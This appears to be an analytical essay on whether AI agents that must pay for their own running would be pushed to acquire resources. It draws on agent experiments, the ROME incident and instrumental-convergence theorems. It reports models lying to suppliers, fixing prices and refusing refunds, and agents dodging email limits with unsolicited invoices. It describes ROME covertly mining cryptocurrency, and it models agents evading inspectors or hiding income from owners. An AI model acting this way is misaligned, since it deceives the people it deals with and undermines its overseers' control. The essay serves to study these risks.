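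An automaton with money to spare can copy itself by renting a new isolated computer, putting money in the child's wallet and writing the child's genesis prompt. A parent could therefore change its child's instructions on purpose, whereas Tierra's first parasite came from one accidental bit flip.

### Advertised and documented

Conway Research calls this the first AI that can "earn its own existence". Its description of the software gives no figures for earnings, lifespans or surviving copies. The software includes a command that lets the creator add money, so an automaton that has run for months may have been funded by its creator rather than by customers. Each automaton has a registered identity on a public blockchain, so outsiders could in principle add up what it receives, but to work out its earnings they would have to know which payments came from its creator.

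A few anecdotes exist, including a post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, written in the voice of an agent running on Conway's service. The post describes launching 371 "worker" agents, all now dead, and attributes their deaths to network faults, timeouts and exhausted credit. Nobody has verified the account. The workers were meant to be short-lived, with tasks of at most four hours, so most of these deaths were probably not failed attempts to survive independently.

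Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions. Five died out and one kept going. The account is second-hand and comes from a company that sells AI services, and even if accurate, it describes only one surviving agent.

### The economic loop

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels through which such an agent could become independent of people. At the first, a sponsor pays for everything. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its costs, but its host can still switch it off, however much money the agent has. At the third, it can start copies of itself with other hosts. At the fourth, it can also rewrite its own methods when conditions change.

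An automaton that rents only from Conway's own cloud service would have the same weakness as the second level, because one company could shut down the parent and all its descendants.

The second level begins at break-even, when

E[R] ≥ C.

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C is its cost over the same period, including model use, other tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

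Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, for one cheap model. Suppose an agent using that model spends another $3 a day on servers, tools and fees, and starts with $270, enough for ten days. Suppose also that making a copy costs $150, with $15 going to setup and $135 to the child's wallet.

| Daily revenue | Daily change in balance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$27 | Stops after 10 days |
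| $18 | −$9 | Stops after 30 days |
| $27 | $0 | Keeps running, but saves nothing towards a copy |
| $32 | +$5 | Saves the price of a copy in 30 days |
| $42 | +$15 | Saves the price of a copy in 10 days |

Between the last two rows, revenue rises by less than a third, but the agent copies itself three times as often. Near break-even, small differences in income or cost have large effects on reproduction. An agent that earned $32 a day and cut its daily costs from $27 to $17 would also save $15 a day, so a self-funding agent can gain as much from cutting costs as from earning more. Tierra's programs gained in a similar way when they evolved to copy themselves in fewer steps.

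Buying a copy is worthwhile only if the child finds income that its parent was not already getting. If parent and child serve the same customers and split the $32, each loses $11 a day, and the child runs out of money in less than two weeks.

An agent that meets the break-even condition on average can still run out of money. Suppose it has a one in ten chance each day of making a $320 sale. Its expected revenue is still $32 a day, comfortably above its costs. But the chance of ten days without a sale is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and after ten such days the agent has stopped. An agent with irregular income therefore has an ordinary financial reason to build up a reserve.

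For the third level, Qu and colleagues require new copies to appear faster than hosts or authorities remove them. In the last row of the table, each agent produces a copy every ten days, so the number of agents grows if they last more than ten days on average before somebody shuts them down.

Qu and colleagues think self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility, but their evidence on earnings is mixed. They cite one agent whose creator reported on LinkedIn that it had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is $28.57 a day, which would leave $1.57 after the costs above, so the agent would need about three months to pay for a copy. They also cite benchmarks in which agents produced work worth more than it cost to run them. But they acknowledge that the agent gets one isolated task at a time in these tests, whereas a business has to keep finding work.

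They list other barriers too. Websites try to detect and ban automated accounts, strangers can trick an agent into sending them money, and profitable work may run out. Human owners may also keep some control. A developer who shares a wallet with all the copies can stop them by withdrawing the money, but can't do this to copies with independent wallets. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to come first because developers want the profits.

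Their main worry about conduct is that an agent rewarded for steady revenue might drift into spam or fraud because it pays better than honest work, even if nobody intended that. They think training in legal and ethical limits would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. In their analysis, the developer sets the agent's goal, which could be long-term survival or simply revenue. Only survival is a persistence objective, but an agent whose goal is revenue still has to pay its bills to pursue it.

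### Tokens and attention in Spore.fun

Spore.fun made reproduction depend on success in a market. According to Phala, the company whose servers hosted the experiment, each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and could reproduce if the token reached a market value of $500,000. Offspring inherited their parent's traits with some mutations. Agents that failed had to "self-destruct", so profit was supposed to decide which agents kept running.

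The agents ran on hardware designed to prevent tampering, and they controlled their own wallets and social media accounts. They could post, interact with people and trade. Because much of this happened in public, researchers could observe the agents much as biologists observe animals in the wild.

A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of units, so it doesn't measure an agent's income. If a token has a billion units and the latest buyer paid a twentieth of a cent for one, its market value is $500,000, though the agent may have received very little. Somebody has to buy units before the agent can spend the money on computing.

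The tokens did not entitle their buyers to any useful work. Such a token gains value mostly when people hear about it and expect others to buy it too, so the agents probably got their resources by attracting human attention, which brought in money from speculators. If so, the rules favoured agents that people found entertaining or exciting, and gave little advantage to agents that used computing efficiently. An agent could do well without taking anything from another agent's wallet, though agents would still compete for a limited pool of buyers.

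It is also unclear how much a token's success depended on the agent. People might buy because the experiment was new, or because a well-known trader mentioned it. The offspring would then inherit traits that had nothing to do with their parent's success, and selection would be weak. Researchers could test this by launching several agents with identical traits and comparing the values of their tokens. Watching the agents' posts can't settle the question, since a successful agent's style may look important only because its token happened to rise.

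Qu and colleagues point out that most agents of this type have also depended on a single source of money, usually tokens like these, so one change in a platform's policy could cut off their income.

### Told to make money in a simulation

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has the best evidence on how current models behave when their goal is profit. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. The prompt says the model will be judged "solely" on its bank balance at the end.

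The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The model is also told in its prompt that it must pay each week for the text it generates, so it pays for some of its own computing. It therefore has to pay to keep running, but this pressure is fairly weak because the starting $500 would cover the daily fee alone for 250 days.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from September. The balances below are averages from solo runs. Some of the behavior described comes from the Arena, a competitive version in which several models run vending machines at the same location.

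| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

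Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The lies to suppliers that met this standard were often careful. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old supplier's prices. In another run, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them.

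Customers did badly too, with Opus 5 paying out just $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also wrote that fixing prices could break US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway. It broke 11 truces with rivals.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, planning to become a rival's wholesale supplier so that it could dictate the rival's prices. The model described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is closer to what people usually mean by seeking power than a false quote is, because the plan was to gain control that would keep benefiting the model.

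The instruction to maximise the balance explains this behaviour more simply than a need to survive does, because it gives a model a reason to make more money however much it already has. Opus 5.5 sent its invented price list on day 200 of one run, and Grok 4.7 gave a supplier a false quote on day 303 of another. By then, neither business was likely to be at risk of missing the daily fee.

One version of the Arena did make persistence an explicit stake. A reference page titled *Andon Labs* quotes the prompt used to test Claude Mythos Preview, which included a warning that only the most profitable agents would carry on after a year. Testing the same model with and without that warning would show whether the warning makes its conduct worse.

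GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so high profits did not require dishonesty. But among Claude models, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of its predecessors' deception and earned less than they had. We can't determine how much lying added to profits by comparing these models, because they also differ in skill. Running one model twice, with a ban on lying enforced in only one of the runs, would be more informative.

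These agents' simulated profits would easily cover their computing costs. Running GPT-6 Sol for a simulated year cost $104 in real model fees, and it made a simulated profit of $13,928, about 134 times as much. Opus 5.5's fees were $476, and its simulated profit was about 18 times that.

### Real customers and real losses

Agents have found it much harder to make a profit outside the simulator. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models devised their own businesses and ran them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model started five businesses on 30 November 2026 with $1,000 apiece, under rules that banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

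| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first by doing very little. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and turned away willing customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Because it wasn't charged for computing, it could stay inactive with little penalty, much as GenProg programs could sleep when their processor use was capped. A self-funding agent that copied Astra's strategy would still run out of money, though more slowly.

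Fable came closer to a working business. If its loss is spending minus revenue, it spent about $1,711 and recovered 41 per cent of that. It turned 1.7 per cent of advertising clicks into sales, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, with the same average sale and no extra costs, it would have taken in about $1,642, nearly enough to cover its spending, which doesn't include its computing bill.

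The agents behaved better than in the simulations, though not perfectly. Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. The rules had already excluded the most obvious way to bother people, and three days was too short for many refund disputes to arise.

Agents did worse in a test with fewer rules, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven agents each got $300, an unlocked computer and a bank account, and were told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had sent 2,797 emails, and their only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 had paid itself.

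Qwen 3.8 offered to check strangers' software for problems. When its email providers blocked it for sending too much, it switched to invoices because the payment company would email them. It sent 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work nobody had ordered. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok also sent invoices after reaching its email limit, and it collected hundreds of job seekers' addresses from a public forum to advertise a CV service. One recipient complained of about three messages a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

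Email limits exist partly to protect people's attention, but both agents treated them as an obstacle. This is resource grabbing in a way the designers did not intend. It fits the drift that Qu and colleagues describe, although it took hours rather than months and the agents had not yet earned anything from it. Persistence was absent, since nobody told the agents to survive, Bottleneck Labs paid for their model use, and the experiment was due to end after three days whatever they did.

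The model bill was about $2,800, or an average of $133 per agent per day, nearly five times the running cost in the earlier example. If an agent had had to pay this itself, $300 would have lasted a little over two days. Most of the agents were asleep more than half the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row, so an agent that worked continuously could have cost more. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which a single agent had unlimited model use for 24 hours. It earned no new revenue and lost $447, of which only about $100 came out of its spending money.

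People also take from agents. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in offices, with combined sales, not profit, of more than $14,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions a machine that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded its agent to give away everything it had. The agent-run shop in the headline was also losing money. For now, customers may be a greater threat to a self-funding agent than it is to them.

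### The ROME incident

Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported a case in which, unlike in the business tests, nobody had told the agent to make money. They were using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, to train an agent called ROME to carry out long tasks with software tools. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes a training system that runs each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain its actions.

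During this work, the agent used some of the graphics processors reserved for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Mining turns computing power into money, because a currency's network rewards certain calculations with coins. The agent also opened a hidden connection to an outside server, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). The research project was the immediate victim, since it lost processor time and faced higher costs.

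Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The researchers first took this for an ordinary break-in and only later traced it to the model.

Accounts differ on what the agent did and when. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an attempt at mining, while Tom's Hardware quotes the paper's description of the agent "quietly diverting compute away from training". Live Science reports that the behaviour did not appear during training, but Axios and The Block report that it did, and the alerts came from training servers. It is also unclear how much computing the agent diverted, whether it earned any coins, and who could have spent them.

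It is harder to explain why the mining happened. The researchers say that no prompt asked for it and call the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that mining helped the agent achieve something else, but it is hard to see what. ROME had no computing bill to pay, and there is no sign that coins would have improved its score. It had no goal of keeping itself running and did not have to do so to operate. If anything, mining took resources away from its training.

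The agent may have reproduced a familiar sequence of commands without having any use for the money. Agents try many actions during training, and the text this one learned from contains many examples of people mining cryptocurrency on servers they have broken into. Training would then preserve the habit only if attempts that included mining also happened to score well. The agent could also have planned to acquire resources, but showing this would require evidence that it had some use in mind for the proceeds.

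The training logs could help separate these possibilities. If mining became more common during training, and especially if it appeared more often in high-scoring attempts, then reinforcement learning was probably encouraging it. A few scattered episodes with no trend would look more like imitation or chance. The agent's written reasoning just before it started mining might also help, though a model's stated reasons are not always the real causes of its behavior.

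## Would agents that must persist be pushed to acquire resources? The arguments

ROME's mining could have been a habit that training preserved or a plan to get money. These two explanations reflect two broader arguments about agents that must fund themselves. The first is that agents that gain more resources may leave more copies of themselves, whatever they want. The second is that an agent that plans may find resources useful for almost any goal. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so an objection to one often doesn't apply to the other.

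### How quickly an advantage spreads

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet the usual conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal rates of copying. For selection to favour gathering resources, having more resources must also cause agents to leave more copies.

Suppose a share x of the agents have some trait. Each of them leaves w copies per generation, while the average agent leaves W. Their share in the next generation is

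x′ = x × w / W.

This is the replicator equation in its step-by-step form. Suppose the trait makes an agent better at collecting money, so that it leaves 1.1 copies for every one that an agent without the trait leaves. If 1 per cent of agents start with the trait, their ratio to the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The two groups are equal in size when 1.1ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations.

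| Generation | Share with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

In the earlier example, an agent that earned $42 a day could pay for a copy every ten days, so 48 generations would take 16 months. An agent that earned $32 a day needed 30 days per copy, so the same number of generations would take about four years.

Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the result. With a 1 per cent advantage instead of 10, the trait needs about 460 generations to reach half the population. If one copy in eleven loses the trait, the 10 per cent advantage disappears. If the trait begins in a single agent whose number of copies varies randomly with an average of 1.1, its line dies out by chance about four times in five.

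The equation also applies to selection against a trait. If developers shut down enough of the agents that hoard money that hoarders leave an average of 0.9 copies for every copy other agents leave, hoarding falls from half the population to 1 per cent in about 44 generations.

### Which conditions self-funding agents meet

Self-funding agents vary because people start them with different instructions and some parent agents write new instructions for their offspring. Systems such as Automaton and Spore.fun also make copying depend on money or a token's market value.

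Inheritance is weaker because a child agent that runs on the same commercial language model as its parent gets most of its behaviour from that model, as do many of its competitors. Selection can act only on the differences between agents, such as their instructions, notes and tools.

Boudry and Friederich ask in *The Selfish Machine* where useful variation would come from, since computers can copy software almost perfectly and most computer viruses spread without changing. Hendrycks's account does not depend on copying errors, because people customise agents and agents may redesign their successors. He requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, and he counts even imitation as a form of inheritance.

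That keeps selection possible but changes what spreads. If one agent finds a way around an email limit and others copy it, the trick can become common even if its inventor leaves no descendants. Boudry and Friederich argue that such borrowing mixes lines of descent and weakens natural selection. They also expect changes to come in large, planned steps. If an agent redesigns its own child, the result depends on what the parent is trying to achieve, so the argument from selection starts to depend on the argument from planning.

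Self-replication may no longer be the main obstacle. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt and another in which language models broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. They add that evolution did not produce these abilities. An agent that copies itself onto a hacked machine avoids paying for computing, so its success would depend on finding vulnerable machines rather than customers.

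Money is the main obstacle for agents that pay. All 15 businesses in the November 2026 test with real money made a loss. A lineage of such agents would need somebody to keep topping up its wallets, and that person would largely decide which agents reproduced.

An agreed way to tell when this has changed would help. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model, not only the model's abilities. For self-funding agents, such an assessment could record how many copies customers' money had paid for and how closely child agents resembled their parents.

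### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Hendrycks expects competition to weaken people's control over which AI systems spread. A company that checks its agents' decisions may lose business to one that lets its agents act alone. Companies would then gradually give agents vague goals, bank accounts and authority over other agents.

He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law gives an advantage. He also compares a system that people can easily switch off with one whose removal would disrupt daily operations. People are more likely to remove the first, so the second lasts longer even if it has no goal of surviving.

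Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. This definition is so broad that it often covers an AI system that puts a person out of work by doing the job more cheaply. Even if selection favours systems that are selfish in this sense, it need not favour theft or hoarding.

Hendrycks accepts part of this point in an appendix, where he separates selfishness from seeking power. An agent that keeps everything for itself may spread less than one that gives resources to its offspring. In the earlier example a copy cost $150, so an agent that saved $9,000 and never spent it could have made 60 copies instead. Selection favours gathering money only as far as it leads to more copies or a longer life.

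### Breeders, and agents that escape them

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that people choose which AI systems spread, much as breeders choose which dogs reproduce. Aggressive dogs often left no offspring because their owners killed them or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became docile. Competition between companies need not undo this kind of selection. Airlines compete for passengers, but customers and regulators penalise unsafe airlines, and flying has become much safer. Selection by people doesn't guarantee safe AI, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

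Hendrycks thinks the distinction between breeding and natural selection matters little here, because competition determines what the breeders choose. A developer who removes a profitable but harmful trait may lose to one who keeps it. This reply is persuasive where customers can't see the harm or where it falls on somebody else, but weaker where customers bear the harm themselves, as airline passengers do.

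Müller and colleagues also question the comparison because farmers have mostly bred animals and plants for traits that don't help them escape, such as the taste of milk, whereas AI developers select for intelligence. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This is a good reason to doubt that skill alone creates a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so we can learn little from it about how well people could control a skilled agent with a bank account and internet access.

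In the later essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the deception seen in language models is only an imitation of human deception. A moth's misleading wing patterns help it leave more offspring, but a language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Deception could, however, help a self-funding agent spread. If a false invoice brings in the money for the agent's next copy, the instructions that led to the invoice are copied too.

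Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that imperfect attempts to stop agents from reproducing would favour those best at evading control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose inspectors shut down 90 per cent of ordinary unauthorised agents in each generation, but only 45 per cent of those that disguise their payments, and every survivor then makes one copy of itself. The number of ordinary agents would fall by 80 per cent each generation, while the number of disguised ones would rise by 10 per cent.

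| Generation | Ordinary agents | Agents that disguise payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 |
| 1 | 198 | 11 |
| 2 | 40 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 13 |

After three generations, the evasive agents are a majority, although there are only three more of them than at the start. The inspectors have removed nearly all the unauthorised agents, but the ones that remain are harder to catch.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". In this example, partial control would be enough. If each survivor made one copy and inspectors caught 55 per cent of the evasive agents, the number of evasive agents would shrink by a tenth each generation. But the required rate rises quickly as copying gets easier. If each survivor made nine copies, inspectors would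 have to catch more than 90 per cent of even the most evasive agents.

### When honest work pays better

Agents can also get resources by being useful, as Avida's organisms gained processor time by doing calculations. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems to multiply if they serve people slightly better. Hendrycks lists usefulness among the traits that would help AI systems spread, but adds that merely appearing useful could help too.

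Which of these spreads depends partly on the chance of being caught. Take the agent that earned $32 a day, had costs of $27 and could therefore buy a copy every 30 days. Suppose sending spam would bring in another $5 a day. This would double its surplus and let it buy a copy every 15 days, but each day there would be some chance that a platform closed its accounts and put it out of business. If there are enough customers for everyone, 100 agents of each kind would become:

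| Daily chance of closure for spammers | Spammers after 30 days | Honest agents after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 200 |
| 1% | 296 | 200 |
| 2.3% | 199 | 200 |
| 5% | 86 | 200 |

Honest agents spread faster once the daily risk exceeds about 2.3 per cent, and at 5 per cent the spammers decline. This can happen even if no agent has a goal of surviving. The rules of the Z80 soup helped limit theft, but platforms, courts and customers would have to impose the penalties on agents that use real money.

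GPT-6 Astra came first in the vending simulation without lying. But the simulation covered only one year and the agents had no descendants, so it can't show which kind of agent would be more common after many generations.

### Why a planner might want resources

The argument from planning applies even to a single agent that never copies itself. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would have a strong drive to preserve themselves unless people designed them not to. A switched-off agent usually can't do much more towards its goal. Money is similarly useful, since an agent that wants to write free science articles has to pay for computing just as one that wants to get rich does.

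In 2012, Bostrom gave the best-known account of this idea, which is called instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized part of the idea using Markov decision processes, which are models where an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives rewards. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible. Power is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have.

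To illustrate the reasoning, suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, somebody switches it off. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose one of three endings. Each of the four outcomes, including being switched off, has a different reward.

1. There are 24 ways to distribute the same four rewards among the outcomes.
2. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them.
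3. In the other 18, the best outcome lies to the right.

Going right is therefore optimal for three-quarters of the possible reward functions because it leads to more outcomes, even though the agent places no special value on staying active. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states the general theorem that one state has at least as much power as another for most reward functions if its options contain a copy of the other state's options.

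Turner and colleagues' original result guaranteed only that at least half of the rearrangements favour keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises that minimum to three-quarters in a small test environment and proves that the tendency can grow with the number of options. In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately would be optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

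Money fits this picture fairly well. An agent with $1,000 can do anything it could do with $100, as long as it can leave the rest unspent. But the theorem doesn't imply that an agent should take money by any available means. If an agent commits fraud and a platform closes its accounts, it could end up with fewer options than if it had worked honestly. The reasoning that supports having money can therefore also support obeying rules, at least while people are likely to detect violations.

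### What the theorems leave out

In these theorems, "most" refers to a count of possible reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that optimal policies "tend to" take an action when it is optimal for most reward functions. But developers don't choose reward functions at random. In the fork example, a quarter of the reward functions favour being switched off. If developers gave every agent one of those, every optimal agent would choose to be switched off.

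The theorems therefore matter most when people don't know what goal training has produced. Even then, training may favour some goals over others, and a trained agent may not act optimally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. This partly addresses the concern about optimality, but it doesn't show which goals training will produce.

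Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's statement also combines two claims. One is that certain aims would help an agent achieve many different goals. The other is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those aims. The first claim doesn't guarantee the second. An extra $1,000 would help a shopkeeper with almost any plan, but she might not rob a bank or work all night to get it, because of the risk or effort involved. The case for an AI agent acquiring resources must likewise account for the expense, effort and risk of getting them.

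*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means for money to "promote" a goal. On one common account, something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. An agent that already has a 99.9 per cent chance of success can therefore gain at most a tenth of a percentage point from more money. The paper concludes that neither this account nor a rival one supports the dangerous versions of instrumental convergence.

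In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that rationality would still favour some kinds of choices, including those that leave less to chance. A self-funding agent might therefore save for a bad month, but it might equally refuse a risky investment or a fraud that could fail. A preference for certainty supports some saving, but it is a poor basis for predicting unlimited accumulation.

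### Breaking even and getting rich

An agent that needs to break even only has to cover its costs, whereas one that aims to maximise its wealth has a reason to seek more money however much it has. If an agent costs $27 a day to run and reliably earns $27 a day, it can keep running indefinitely, and more money would help only if it had some other use for it.

Irregular income makes reserves useful, but the amount needed may be modest. Suppose an agent has a one in ten chance of a sale each day, as in the earlier example. The chance that a dry spell starting today will last at least 44 days is about one in 100, and covering 44 days of costs takes $1,188. Doubling the reserve to $2,376 covers 88 days and reduces the chance of running out during that dry spell to about one in 10,000.

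Each additional $1,188 therefore buys a much smaller improvement in safety. An agent that only has to keep its risk below 1 per cent can stop saving once it reaches that level. An agent that tries to maximise its chance of surviving always has a reason to save more, although the benefit soon becomes tiny. How a persistence objective is worded could therefore matter more than whether an agent has one.

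An agent with other goals may also decide that more money isn't worth the harm. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that nation states can seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, since they may also care somewhat about people elsewhere. The same could be true of AI systems that want some power.

An agent that settles for a good-enough outcome can still tend to keep its options open. At the fork, such an agent might accept either of the two best outcomes and choose between them at random. Averaged over all the ways of distributing the rewards, it would still go right three-quarters of the time. But it would have no reason to keep gathering money once it had enough for an acceptable outcome.

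Competition can change how much income is enough. Suppose two agents each have daily costs of $27. One stops earning each day once it has covered them, and the other earns $42 a day. If they serve different customers and cannot copy themselves, both can last. If surplus money buys copies, the agent earning $42 could become 1,024 agents after 100 days, provided there was work for them all. The first agent would still be running, but nearly all the agents would be the higher earner and its descendants.

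The first agent gets into trouble when these descendants start taking its customers or driving up the price of computing. If its daily computing bill rises from $24 to $34, it has to earn $37 a day to keep the same $3 surplus. It could find more income, but it could also use a cheaper model, as Tierra's programs became shorter when processor time was scarce.

A rule that keeps only the top earners has a similar effect even without copying. Claude Mythos Preview's vending test included a warning that only the most profitable agents would continue, which made survival depend on earning more than others. Under such a rule, an agent whose only goal is survival has a reason to keep increasing its profits as long as a rival might overtake it.

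This competition can favor acquiring more resources without directly changing any agent's goal. It can remove agents that stop at breaking even, leaving those that keep acquiring, or it can lead an agent that aims to survive to conclude that it needs a larger surplus. The first process takes generations, but a capable planner could reach that conclusion in its first week.

The effect of competition also depends on who keeps the surplus. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once merged to form the ancestor of complex cells. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes the idea as speculative. A self-funding agent with its own wallet is a move away from such a merger, because it can prosper while its owner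 loses money.

An owner could bring its agents' interests closer to its own by withdrawing everything above a fixed reserve each day. Extra income would then no longer buy extra copies, so selection would favour agents that earned more than they needed less strongly. But an agent with a goal of surviving might have a reason to hide some of its income from its owner.
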